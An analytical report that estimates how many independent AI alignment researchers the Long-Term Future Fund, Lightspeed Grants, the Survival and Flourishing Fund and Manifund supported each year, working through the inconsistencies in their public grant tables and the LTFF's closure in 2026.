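# The number, size and duration of grants to individual alignment researchers

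## What counts as a grant to an individual alignment researcher, and what records exist?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. In experimental work, researchers look inside a trained model for the structures that produce a given behaviour (this is called interpretability), or test whether a model will deceive its overseers. Conceptual work is closer to mathematics or philosophy, and includes questions such as what it would mean for a machine to have a goal. Most people who do alignment research for a living have an employer, usually an AI company, a nonprofit or a university. A smaller number work independently. They choose a problem, spend some months on it and live on grants, which a few philanthropic funders have offered since about 2017.

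*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists sixteen months of grants by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), including such grants and many of other kinds. Its notes show two routes into independent work. Many participants in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers for some weeks, have then taken LTFF grants for their own projects. Other researchers work independently because they lack a job. Thomas Larsen, a fund manager, recommended $50,000 for Joseph Bloom to study the internal circuits of decision transformers, a type of model. Larsen also urged Bloom to apply to AI safety organisations, because he thought people generally get more done inside one. He thought it likely that none would hire Bloom, and in that case considered the grant a good use of money. The fund expected its grantees to work full-time but did not give them health insurance, an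 office or operations support. Caleb Parikh, another manager, conceded that a stipend often offers less security than a job.

Grants mostly pay for time, through a stipend that covers rent and food while the person works. But the same 2023 list includes $11,300 for Andrei Alexandru's computing costs, $7,500 for Naoya Okamoto to take a university course in the mathematics of machine learning, and $1,500 for Smitha Milli to take part in a symposium at Oxford. Many grants cover several kinds of expense. Darryl Wright's $150,000 covered a year's stipend, travel and equipment. The fund's next payout report (its public list of the grants it made in a period), by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, splits a grant of $121,575 to the video maker Robert Miles into a $71,000 stipend and $50,000 for contractors and other expenses. The size of a grant therefore can't be treated as a salary, and few entries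 show how much of it is the stipend.

Governments and companies also fund alignment research, usually through institutions. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has an Alignment Project with £27 million from several partners, which drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in its first round. This report covers much smaller grants to individuals.

### The four funders

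The LTFF was part of EA Funds, a group of charitable funds that grew out of the effective altruism movement. Its money came from large and small donors, with about 45% in 2022 coming from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Individuals could apply directly, and a handful of fund managers, most of whom had other work in the field, decided which applications to fund. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants for all purposes over the fund's lifetime, worth just under $35 million in total. The fund no longer exists. Its managers announced the closure on 11 August 2026, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons, including that grants to individuals were among the grants that created disproportionate legal work for the charity behind the fund. The successor,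 the Transformative AI Fund, still takes applications from individuals.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds most of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends. Panels of evaluators, called Recommenders, state how much they value funding each applicant. An algorithm called the S-Process converts their answers into grant amounts, which Tallinn can adjust. Individuals can apply only if a registered charity has already agreed to receive and administer the money as their fiscal sponsor.

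Lightspeed Grants used the same method in 2023 but let individuals apply without a sponsor, and found one for them where necessary. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, organised Lightspeed, with Tallinn as the main funder and about five evaluators.

Manifund is an online platform where donors give budgets to regrantors, people with standing in the field who award the money at their own discretion. Each regrantor in the 2025 programme had $100,000 or more, according to Manifund (2025). The intended grant size was $5,000 to $50,000. Individuals can post proposals on the site, and regrantors can also approach people who have not applied.

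These methods of deciding produce different numbers of public records for the same project. Under the S-Process as Lightspeed described it, if four evaluators would each give a project $1,000, the algorithm returns $750 to each of them to spend elsewhere, so the project gets $1,000 in total and one row in the public table. If four Manifund regrantors each fund a project, the public list has at least four rows for it. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows 331 grants to 201 projects, so counting each row as a person would overstate the number of people by more than half even if every project were one person, and many are not.

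### The narrow and the broad count

A grant counts as individual if it pays for a person's own work or study. The recipient may be a named person, an anonymous one, or a team of up to four with no organisation behind it. Money that passes through a fiscal sponsor still qualifies, since the count would otherwise miss much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) support for individuals. For example, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Lightcone Infrastructure as the receiving charity for John Wentworth's research. The LTFF sometimes used sponsors too, as when the charity FAR AI administered the fund's $40,000 grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn a piece of research into an academic paper.

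Grants can therefore be counted in two ways. The narrow count includes only grants to individuals for technical or conceptual alignment research that no employer or university pays them to do. The broad count adds grants for upskilling (study or practice to enter the field, with little or no research output required), for degree study, for research on AI governance, and for equipment, travel or computing for AI safety work. Most people who ask how many independent alignment researchers there are have the narrow count in mind. The broad count is closer to the number of people these funders helped in some way.

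Five entries from the LTFF's April 2023 table show how the rules work.

| Grantee in the table | Amount | Purpose | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | $180,000 | One-year stipend for research on natural abstraction | Yes | Yes |
| Chu Chen | $96,000 | One-year stipend for upskilling in technical alignment research | No | Yes |
| Ondrej Bajgar | $11,579 | Support during two years of an AI safety PhD at Oxford | No | Yes |
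| Josiah Lopez-Wild | $2,500 | A new computer for alignment work | No | Yes |
| Victor Warlop | $316,000 | SERI MATS, a programme for alignment researchers | No | No |

Wentworth's grant clearly belongs in the narrow count, since it paid for a year of research into whether different minds, human or artificial, would arrive at the same concepts. Chen's is outside it only because its stated purpose includes the word "upskilling". The table calls both grants research stipends, but the LTFF used that phrase for study and research alike. The amount doesn't distinguish study from research either, as Garrett Baker received the same $96,000 as Chen for twelve months of alignment research. Bajgar was taking a degree, and his top-up of under $6,000 a year cannot have covered his living costs. Lopez-Wild received the computer for a summer fellowship and some programming.

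Warlop's entry distorts the totals most if it is counted as a grant to an individual. The table has a person's name beside $316,000, but in the write-up of the same grant the recipient is the SERI MATS programme, and the money paid for a scheme with seven mentors and their scholars. Taken at face value, the five entries are five people and $606,079, more than half of which is this one grant. The broad count gives four people and $290,079, and the narrow count gives one person and $180,000.

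Jessica Rumbelow's $195,000 grant is excluded for the same reason as Warlop's. It was seed funding for a new company, Leap Laboratories. A less obvious exclusion is a $115,411 grant in the name of Alexander Turner, who studies how goals form inside trained models. It paid five team members, one more than the rule allows. The limit of four is arbitrary, but some limit has to separate a few people working on a project from an unincorporated organisation.

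The name column is also misleading in the other direction. Lucius Bushnaq and two colleagues are all named on one grant of $125,000, but a second grant, of $72,560, is in Bushnaq's name alone even though, judging by its purpose, it paid two people.

Some entries don't fit the rules. Zhengbo Xiang received $30,000 for eighteen months of "independent alignment research and upskilling", which is partly research and partly training. Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 for two years of mathematical work on alignment, but this was half of her stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, paid the rest. Read strictly, the narrow rule excludes Kosoy because an employer was paying for the same work. That seems wrong for someone who depended on a grant for half her income, and a more lenient reader would include her. An anonymous grantee received $45,000 for a technical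 project in an academic lab, but the entry doesn't show whether the university was also paying.

### Faults common to the records

Even with firm rules, the records are imprecise, as the April 2023 report shows. Its header gives total grants of $12.6 million, but the report then lists $13.0 million in total funding recommended and $12.16 million paid out. The $12.6 million may just be $12.16 million with a digit missing. The gap between recommended and paid funding is real, because recommended grants are paid later or not at all. Three of the grants that Bergal and colleagues describe had been approved but not paid when they wrote: $220,000 for Turner, $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish and $10,840 for Robert Long. The fund had also referred two grants, worth $501,000 in total, to other funders. These five grants add up to about $0.83 million, close to the gap of $0.84 million. They may well explain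 it, but the report contains no reconciliation and the match could be luck.

The public tables mostly record what was recommended rather than what was paid. The April 2023 table lists Turner's $220,000 alongside grants that the fund had already paid. EA Funds describes its *Grants Database*, which holds 1,591 grants from all its funds between 2017 and 2025, as a list of recommended grants. The SFF warns that some of its recommendations may never become grants, and that sponsors and purposes may change after publication. Some of the money that is paid may also be returned. Gabriel Mukobi had a $40,680 grant for tuition during a master's degree, but he graduated a term early and did not need the full sum.

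A fund may also list a grant that another funder paid for. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) includes $50,000 for Wentworth among its highlights, but notes that the fund recommended the grant to a private funder and did not use its own donations. This hardly affects a count of people funded, but including the grant would overstate the fund's own spending.

The amount recorded for a single grant can be off by a factor of nearly two, and most entries have no write-up to check against. Solomon Sia, who was to advise on American regulation of prediction markets, received $71,000 according to the write-up and $138,000 according to the table. The write-up mentions a collaborator, so the larger figure may cover both people, but nothing in the report confirms this. For a gathering of the winners of a contest on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, the write-up lists $54,543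 to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, while the table lists $72,000 to Kyle Scott. Neither grant is included in the narrow or the broad count, so these errors don't affect them.

In the April 2023 report, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. These grants, roughly one in six, are missing from the table, so we cannot classify them. They averaged about $27,000, compared with about $37,000 for all paid grants, which is consistent with most of them being grants to individuals but does not establish it. Roughly seventy other grants are in the table under the label "Anonymous", with an amount and a purpose. A row listing $120,000 for research on truthful AI is easy to classify, for example, but we cannot tell whether the same person received another grant in the table.

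In the following report, which covers May 2023 to March 2024, 25 grantees who received a total of $790,251 are anonymous, and another 13 who received $529,819 are missing from the report. Linchuan Zhang, its main author, had come to like anonymous grants less. They were originally meant to protect people with sensitive personal reasons or dangerous findings, but Zhang suspected that some grantees now asked for anonymity only because a public funding source can be a nuisance. At least one other manager disagreed. The Transformative AI Fund plans to leave private grants out of its database and include them only in aggregate figures, so this gap in the records will probably outlast the LTFF.

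Reports also come late. The April 2023 report covers grants from January 2022 onward and quotes the fund's reserves as of 3 July 2023, so the public had to wait about a year and a half to read about the earliest grants. Lightspeed's records are worse in this respect. Its awards appear in a table by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), where most entries that appear to be for individuals give a surname and a two- or three-word topic, and the columns for purpose and receiving charity read "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement".

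One person may hold several grants. The April 2023 report gives 327 as both the number of grantees and the number of grants paid out, but its table shows that the two numbers cannot be equal. Lopez-Wild received a grant for a computer and, eight months later, $8,000 as a PhD student. Logan Smith has two grants of $40,000 in 2022. Maximilian Kaufmann has grants of $7,000 and $20,000, and a "Max Kaufmann" has $45,000 for nine months of work as an early-career alignment researcher. They are almost certainly the same man, but a program that matches names would count them as two people.

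Smith's first grant, from January 2022, was for language-model tools to help alignment researchers. Zhang and colleagues list a $40,000 grant to Smith with practically the same description among the highlights of their later period, but the comments below it are about quite different research. Either the fund made a new grant and someone pasted in an old description, or one grant appears in two reports. Anyone adding the reports together has to decide whether to count one grant or two.

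One project may also have several funders. Bloom received $50,000 from the LTFF in February 2023, and the Lightspeed list includes $52,000 later that year for "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study", which, judging by the name and subject, appears to be the same researcher continuing the same work. He should count once among the people funded in 2023, but both grants should count towards the total amount. Funders also fund each other. The same SFF table lists grants to the LTFF of $564,000 from the SFF and $197,659 from Lightspeed, so adding up the funders' outlays counts some of Tallinn's dollars twice. This overlap has grown in 2026. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses a version of the S-Process and accepts individuals, has the LTFF as one of its funders and has imported live applications from both the LTFF and Manifund.

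For these reasons the counts that follow are ranges. The low end includes only entries whose stated purpose clearly fits the rule, treats rows with the same name or an obvious variant as one person, and leaves out people like Kosoy whose employer pays part of the cost. The high end includes the mixed cases, assumes that each anonymous row is a new person, and counts every member of a team of up to four. Grants are counted in the year the funder decided on them, because most payment dates are not public. Neither end includes the omitted grantees, because there is no evidence for placing them. They need a separate allowance, which for the sixteen months to April 2023 could be anywhere from none to all 52 of them.

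## How many individual researchers did the Long-Term Future Fund support each year?

By a narrow count, the LTFF paid between 35 and 70 people a year to do alignment research without an employer in 2022 and 2023, its two busiest years. The broad count for those years is 66 to 114 people a year. In 2021 the narrow count was only 9 to 14 people. The figures for 2019, 2020 and the period after April 2024 are much rougher.

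| Year of award | Grants listed, all purposes | Narrow: grants | Narrow: people | Broad: grants | Broad: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 49 | at least 5 | at least 5 | at least 11 | at least 10 |
| 2020 | 35 | at least 2 | at least 2 | at least 4 | at least 4 |
| 2021 | 77 | 13–16 | 9–14 | 27–32 | 20–30 |
| 2022 | 186 | 46–62 | 35–63 | 93–110 | 66–111 |
| 2023 | 162 | 44–66 | 38–70 | 94–110 | 74–114 |
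| January–April 2024 | 41 | 20–25 | 19–25 | 24–27 | 22–27 |
| May 2024–August 2026 | roughly 190–270 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The low figure for people counts only distinct names, so it can be smaller than the low figure for grants. It counts a team once and adds no one for anonymous rows, because an anonymous grantee may also hold a grant under their own name.

The yearly figures can't be added because some people appear in several years. From the start of 2021 to April 2024, the narrow count is between 85 and about 155 different people.

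The next table gives the amounts in millions of dollars. It leaves out $110,000 that the LTFF recommended in 2021 but private funders paid.

| Year of award | All listed grants | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.30 | 0.43–0.63 | 1.41–1.73 |
| 2022 | 7.57 | 2.10–2.68 | 3.22–3.64 |
| 2023 | 5.19 | 1.89–2.56 | 2.95–3.45 |
| January–April 2024 | 2.23 | 0.83–1.24 | 0.97–1.28 |

The fund also paid for work on pandemics, forecasting, nuclear war and community building, and it supported organisations. Grants in the broad count made up somewhat under half of the listed money in 2022 and between 57% and 67% in 2023. The total fell by almost a third between those years, but spending on individuals in AI safety fell much less.

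### Coding the tables

Three reports cover 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists 27 grants, worth $1,650,795, made since the previous November. It doesn't date the individual grants, so this section counts them all under 2021, though a few may have been made in the last weeks of 2020. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) lists 18 grants worth $982,469. The Long-Term Future Fund's December report gives totals of 34 grantees and about $2.1 million, and names or describes 32 of the grantees.

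Much of the money for individuals in 2021 went to degrees. Amon Elders received $250,000 for a PhD in computer science with a focus on AI safety, more than half the total for all the clearly narrow grants that year. The fund manager Adam Gleave saw a strong case for funding talented people's PhDs on relevant topics, but often hesitated because most good candidates can find money elsewhere, so those who apply to a small charitable fund are disproportionately people other funders have turned down. It therefore mattered to him that Elders was ineligible for most British funding after Brexit.

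The table by Bergal and colleagues has 261 rows for January 2022 to April 2023, each with a decision date. The next report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), covers 141 paid grants over eleven months. The accompanying list has 122 rows, including eleven from April 2024, after the reporting period ends. Six more grants appear only in the write-ups. The broad count includes three of these six, all placed under 2023 here, although two have no date.

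The 122 rows in this second set of records, the six extra write-ups and the 13 grantees who asked the fund to leave them out add up to exactly 141, but only if Logan Smith's $40,000 is counted once. Smith has a row in October 2023 for work on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable features inside a language model, and the fund's comments on his highlighted grant are about that work. The highlighted grant's description, of tools to help alignment researchers, is therefore most likely left over from his January 2022 grant.

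Most rows were easy to classify. A few were not, and they account for the width of the ranges:

- Jay Bailey's $50,000 in June 2023 is in the name of AI Safety Support Ltd, but it paid for six months of his own research on interpretability. It counts as an individual grant in both the low and the high figures.
- Lucius Bushnaq and Avery Griffin each have a row of about $32,000 in May 2023, and both descriptions mention a stipend for two people. They are almost certainly the two people, so the rows count as two and not four.
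- Lukas Fluri received $37,120 to do an unpaid internship on making AI systems safer. He had a host organisation, but it was not paying him, so he is in the narrow count.
- Nick Hay received $150,000 to do alignment research as a visiting scholar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Zachary Furman received $40,000 to work in a research group at the University of Melbourne. Both appear only in the high figures, because the university may have paid part of the cost.
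- An anonymous grantee received $275,000 in March 2024 for a stipend, computing and contractors to build an interpretability platform. This could be one person or the beginnings of an organisation. It alone makes up two thirds of the gap between the low and high narrow amounts for 2024.

Another reader would probably classify a handful of each year's rows differently. The most common difficulty is that some grants combine research and study. Brian Porter's $60,000, for instance, paid for a year of "independent research and upskilling" during a move out of academic philosophy. Eleven rows in 2022 and thirteen in 2023 mix research with study, expenses or career exploration. I included all of them in the broad count, but only in the high figure of the narrow count.

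### Grants missing from the lists

Public reporting has been optional for LTFF grantees since July 2021, so the tables above leave out grantees who asked the fund not to report on them. There were 52 such grantees in the period to April 2023 and 13 in the next period.

For the first of these periods, the public table lists 261 grants totaling $10.03 million. Adding the 52 hidden grantees brings this to 313 grants and about $11.4 million, still short of the 327 grants and $12.16 million paid that the fund reports. Some hidden grantees may have held more than one grant, which could explain the difference in number but not the missing $0.7 million. The public table may be incomplete.

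We don't know what the hidden grants were for. If they had the same mixture of purposes as the public ones, 13 to 18 of the 52 would belong in the narrow count and 26 to 31 in the broad one. Of the 13 grants left out of the later report, the same method puts 5 to 7 in the narrow count and 8 or 9 in the broad one. If these additions are spread evenly over the months, the narrow count rises to about 45 to 76 people in 2022 and 45 to 79 in 2023. These seem the best estimates for the two years, though they depend on an assumption that nobody outside the fund can check. At the extreme, if all 52 grants were from 2022 and went to independent researchers, that year's figure would be 115.

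The assumption may well be wrong in some cases. The December 2021 report states a total of $2.08 million, but the listed grants that the fund itself paid for add up to $1.67 million. That leaves about $0.4 million for two hidden grantees. Even if the total wrongly includes the grants passed to private funders, about $0.3 million remains. Grants of that size more often went to organisations than to people.

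The 25 anonymised grantees in the 2023–24 report are less of a problem because the purposes of their grants are public. Zhang and colleagues put their total at $790,251, but the 25 anonymous entries add up to $1.01 million, perhaps because the fund had not yet paid everything it had approved. Only four of the 25 clearly belong in the narrow count, and another four might. The rest included grants for a master's degree, a YouTube channel, biosecurity travel and research on controlling exports of AI chips. One of the eight clear or possible grants paid two researchers, so the anonymous grants add at most nine people to the narrow count over the whole period.

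### 2019 and 2020

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made three rounds of grants in 2019: 21 grants totaling $875,150 in April (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*), 13 totaling $415,697 in August (Long-Term Future Fund, *August 2019*), and 15 totaling $466,000 in November (Habryka, 2019).

Only three people on the April list clearly belong in the narrow count: Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, who received $30,000 each. Kunapuli was looking to biology for ideas about how a system can explore safely. Srinivasan hoped to make it possible to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent. The fund manager Alex Zhu advocated for all three, and wrote of each that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. MIRI researchers were to assess their work. Alexander Turner also received $30,000, but he counts towards the broad figure because he was a PhD student who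 wanted to spend less time teaching.

The November list adds John Wentworth and Joe Collman, whose later grants were for alignment research. The broad count rises to at least eleven grants with three August recipients: Joar Skalse, who was studying machine learning to prepare for safety research; Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy; and an anonymous PhD student whose grant the fund renewed in 2021.

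The fund made 35 grants in 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) lists 13, its *September 2020* (2020) lists 12 and its *November 2020* (2020) lists 10. The grants total $1.39 million, consistent with the fund's later statement that it spent $1.4 million that year. Collman and Turner both received money for alignment research. Tushant Jha received $40,000 for a mixture of alignment work, broader strategy and training, and the graduate student Vincent Luczkow received a supplement to his income. Vanessa Kosoy also received a grant late in the year, but the low figures exclude her for the reason already given.

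These are minimum figures, based on the April 2019 list and on grantees whose work other reports describe. We can estimate the full numbers from the share of grants that went to independent researchers in the better-documented rounds, which was one in seven in April 2019 and at most about one in five in 2021. If those shares held for all grants in 2019 and 2020, the fund made seven to ten narrow grants in 2019 and five to seven in 2020. So it seems very unlikely that the fund supported more than about a dozen independent alignment researchers in either year.

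### After April 2024

The payout reports end in spring 2024, but the fund stayed open for another 28 months. The EA Funds database runs to 2025, but its total combines the LTFF with three other funds (for animal welfare, global health and the effective altruism community), so it can't be used to count alignment researchers.

Subtracting earlier rounds from the lifetime total gives a rough estimate of the LTFF's grants over the last 28 months. Over its lifetime, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. The rounds from 2019 to April 2024 account for 631 grants and about $25.4 million, including non-public grants. That leaves about 190 grants and $9.5 million, or about 270 grants and $12.5 million if the lifetime total covers only public grants. Both estimates include whatever the fund gave in 2017 and 2018, so the true numbers are somewhat lower.

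The fund was making fewer grants well before it closed. Even the larger figure is under ten grants a month, compared with about 20 a month in the period to April 2023 and 13 in the following eleven months.

The Long-Term Future Fund could have made anywhere from 20 to 70 narrow grants a year after April 2024, a range too wide to show whether it supported more or fewer independent researchers than before. The estimate depends on whether the narrow share of listed grants continued at its 2023 level, which was at least 27%, or its early 2024 level, which may have been as high as 61%.

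### Why the numbers rose and fell

The growth began with a rise in applications. The November 2020 round attracted three times as many applications as the previous round, and twice as many that the managers rated highly. The fund did not know why, and added a question to its application form to find out. In 2021 it replaced fixed rounds with rolling applications, so people no longer had to wait for a deadline.

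The fund also received more money at about the same time. In spring 2021 the managers thought they could spend $3–8 million that year, at least twice what they had spent in 2020. Jaan Tallinn gave $675,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and two large institutional grants followed at the end of the year. Asya Bergal, the fund's chair at the time, expected it to rely mainly on large donors from then on.

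| Period | Applications a month | Grants paid a month | Accepted, of all applications | Accepted, without desk rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | 35 | 6–7 | not given | 54% |
| January 2022–April 2023 | 69 in 2022, 90 in 2023 | 20 | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| May 2023–March 2024 | 75 | 13 | 19.3% | 23.7% |

Excluding desk rejections, which a fund makes without a full evaluation, the LTFF approved about half of the applications it considered up to April 2023 and fewer than a quarter afterwards. Applications also fell, from 90 a month to 75, but this mattered much less than the lower approval rate. The fund approved 159 of the 825 applications it counted in the later period, whereas it would have approved about 309 if it had accepted 37.4% of them.

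The figures for the earlier period are not fully consistent. At 69 and then 90 applications a month, the fund would have received nearly 1,200. A 37.4% acceptance rate would mean about 440 grants, well above the 327 it paid. Some applicants presumably withdrew, and other applications may have been undecided when the managers calculated the rate. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the fall in the acceptance rate, but it makes the exact size of the fall uncertain.

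The main reason for the fall was that less money became available for projects concerned with the long-term future after FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to such projects, collapsed in November 2022. Managers give each application a numerical score and make a grant if the score is above the funding bar, which they raised at the end of that year. The table shows three grants in December, compared with 19 in November, and none of the three clearly belongs in the narrow count. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022.

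The fund then ran short of cash itself. On 3 July 2023 it had $992,871 in reserve, about one month's spending. It put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the applications that met its funding bar, and said it hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. The fund raised the bar several more times, to a peak around September 2023.

The monthly figures follow this closely. September has eight listed grants, two of them clearly narrow, and October has 19, ten of them clearly narrow. Part of the October increase may be grants that had been waiting for money. Open Philanthropy had offered to match small donations at two to one, up to $3.5 million, and donors used the full amount. By spring 2024 the bar was back to about its early-2023 level.

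A higher bar affected some applicants more than others. The clearly narrow count was 46 grants in 2022 and 44 in 2023. Small grants for study, equipment and governance work also held up through 2023. But in the first four months of 2024, only one grant clearly fell into that group, while 20 went to alignment research. Nine of those 20 mention the MATS programme, usually because the grantee was extending a project begun there. When the managers considered funding Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree, they asked whether he was a better use of the money than the weakest MATS graduate they would fund. If they compared other applicants in this way, a beginner with no research to show would have found it much harder to justify a grant than in 2022. Four months is a short period, though, and the pattern may not have lasted.

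The managers also became stricter about funding interpretability research on models' internal workings. They thought other funders and employers now supported this work well, partly because of progress by the LTFF's own grantees.

### The closure

By 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund was no longer short of money. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund in its last years, announced its closure when it still had about $3.7 million to spend. The reasons he gave in the closing post were mostly about what he and the other managers wanted to do with their time. He wrote for himself and noted that the others might disagree with parts of his account.

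When the LTFF began in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety. Since then, other funders have set up large programmes for technical research, policy and people changing careers, and employees of AI companies may soon give billions of dollars. Parikh doubted that the field mainly lacked time to evaluate applications, though the extra money might be expected to make experienced grantmakers more valuable. He thought the field more urgently needed people who notice important ideas that others have overlooked, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to become such a person because it leaves little time to build organisations or do technical work. The LTFF had tried to avoid this problem by relying on part-time managers with other jobs in the field, but they had come to see those jobs as more valuable than grantmaking. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons.

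Parikh's other reason was the legal complexity of some grants, especially those to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed the fund's parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), to risk. Parikh found himself increasingly limiting what he would consider to what CEA could easily handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it.

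As early as 2019, CEA refused to pay a $20,000 grant that the fund's managers had recommended for Lauren Lee, because it did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. She revised the application, but CEA declined it again as outside the fund's scope, and a private donor funded it instead. In 2021 the fund referred Peter Hartree's $60,000 grant for independent study to a private funder, because it is sometimes hard to prove that such study benefits the public. It also referred a $50,000 grant for Wentworth's research because the plan was so open-ended. The 2023 report has three appendices that the fund's lawyers asked for, on how it sets stipends, who is eligible, and why paying people to study serves a charitable purpose.

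The legal burden did not stop the LTFF from making dozens of grants a year to independent researchers, and Parikh says that most of what it funded was comfortably within what CEA could do. The burden seems to have been one of several reasons the managers left, but it is not evidence that a charity can't fund independent researchers. The Transformative AI Fund can still make these grants, and CEA is working on simpler procedures for them.

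The managers chose not to hand the LTFF to a new team under the same name because they saw its record as the product of particular people's judgement, and thought their successors should earn their own reputation. About $2.8 million of the remaining money is for existing applicants and other projects within the old fund's scope, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, with the departing managers making the decisions. The other roughly $0.9 million goes to the Transformative AI Fund. The combined total of about $3.7 million is slightly more than the LTFF spent on the whole broad count in 2023, though organisations will also compete for it.

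## How many did Lightspeed Grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund support?

These three funders supported far fewer independent alignment researchers than the LTFF. Lightspeed Grants funded between 11 and 24 researchers in its only round, in 2023. The SFF mostly supports organisations, but recommended grants for three or four independent researchers in 2025. Manifund's regrantors backed 88 projects between April 2025 and June 2026. As many as 24 of these may belong in the narrow count, but only one clearly does.

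| Round | Awards or projects, all purposes | Narrow: recipients | Narrow: $ million | Broad: recipients | Broad: $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed, 2023 | 95 | 11–24 | 0.96–2.18 | 20–31 | 1.11–2.40 |
| SFF, 2024 | 80 | 0–2 | 0–0.24 | 0–2 | 0–0.24 |
| SFF, 2025 | 89 | 3–4 | 0.70–1.29 | 3–4 | 0.70–1.29 |
| SFF, 2026 | about 115 | 1–3 | 0.21–0.73 | 1–3 | 0.21–0.73 |
| Manifund, April 2025–June 2026 | 88 | 1–24 | 0.04–0.37 | 17–34 | 0.13–0.47 |

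A recipient in this table is a person or a small team, because the lists rarely show how many people shared an award.

The low narrow figures for Lightspeed and Manifund leave out anyone who received $20,000 or less, a rule that the LTFF's tables did not need. The lists from Lightspeed and Manifund seldom show whether an award paid for someone's time or for expenses, and $5,000 for "AI safety research" could easily have bought computing or topped up a doctoral student's income. Without this rule, the low narrow figures would be 16 for Lightspeed and 10 for Manifund. The low broad figures, which allow for students and expenses, include the small awards.

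### How the S-Process divides the money

In the S-Process, short for "simulation process", evaluators draw a curve for each applicant showing how much good they think the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The funders decide how much money each evaluator can distribute.

The algorithm calculates what each evaluator would fund alone and refunds any overlap. The evaluators then spend their refunds on whatever they would fund next, and the algorithm repeats this until almost nothing is left to refund.

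Suppose two evaluators have $100,000 each, and both would give the first $60,000 to the same researcher. One would spend the remaining $40,000 on a workshop, and the other would give it to a second researcher. The first researcher needs only $60,000, so each evaluator pays $30,000 and has $70,000 left. If they keep to their second choices, the workshop and the second researcher get $70,000 each.

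An applicant may receive only part of the amount requested, because the curves cover every level of funding. Lightspeed Grants invited requests for $5,000 to $5 million, but its two smallest awards were $1,000 each. The size of an S-Process award is therefore a poor guide to what the researcher needed or planned to do.

The method favours applicants whom at least one evaluator is excited about over those whom everyone mildly likes. In 2024, the SFF had a main panel of six evaluators and two specialist panels of three. According to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the main panel gave nothing to Eisenstat Research Directions, but the panel on AI and freedom gave it $103,000. The method ought to help researchers with unusual ideas, who might struggle to persuade a committee that decides by average score.

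### Lightspeed's only round

Oliver Habryka announced Lightspeed Grants in June 2023, after more than five years of grantmaking at the LTFF and the SFF. He thought existing funders made applicants fill in needlessly complicated forms and then wait months for an answer. He also disliked what he called "donor-chicken", where each donor holds back to see whether another will pay first. The Lightspeed form was meant to take an hour or two. Most applicants would hear back within 60 days, and those who opted into faster "venture grants" within 14. Members of the SFF's existing quick-grant programme paid for the venture grants from their budgets in that programme.

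Lightspeed Grants advertised a budget of $5 million, but the round grew to $9.62 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists Lightspeed's awards beside its own for the second half of 2023, and the 95 amounts in the Lightspeed column add up to the stated total.

Lightspeed split its awards into two tranches. The table lists each full award, followed by the first tranche in brackets. James Payor's entry, for instance, is $266,000 with $210,000 in brackets, which leaves $56,000 for the second tranche. Across the whole round, the first tranche totals about $5.7 million and the second about $3.9 million. The most likely explanation is that the evaluators first divided roughly the advertised budget and later received more money, though Lightspeed gave no reason for the split in its announcement.

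Seven of the 24 possible narrow recipients, including Joseph Bloom, have $0 in brackets because their whole award came in the second tranche. Treating the bracketed numbers as final awards would miss these seven people and undercount the total for all 24 by about $0.8 million.

### Coding the Lightspeed table

Slightly more than half of the 95 rows begin with what looks like a surname. Many of these awards were not for research. Schnabel's $404,200 was for litigation, Gleave's $187,500 was for a summit, and Elmore's $88,900 was for a campaign to pause AI development. "Campos Safer AI Project", at $325,800, appears to be a grant to SaferAI, an organisation the SFF had funded the year before. Elizabeth Van Nostrand appears to have received three grants, worth $101,800 in total, at least two of which were for work on nutrition or stimulants.

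Eleven rows have a surname, a recognisable alignment topic and an amount that could plausibly have paid one person. They make up the low narrow count:

| Label in the table | Award |
|---|---|
| Payor Alignment Research | $266,000 |
| Jha Agent Foundations Research | $100,400 |
| Nabeshima Interpretability Study | $88,900 |
| Thibodeau Alignment Research | $88,000 |
| Levoso Algorithm Interpretability | $86,000 |
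| Shai Interpretability Research | $75,500 |
| Farnik Interpretability | $60,000 |
| Bloom's Trajectory Models Study | $52,000 |
| Carroll Developmental Interpretability | $50,900 |
| Jose Interpretability Research | $50,300 |
| Bhatt AI Safety Research | $40,000 |

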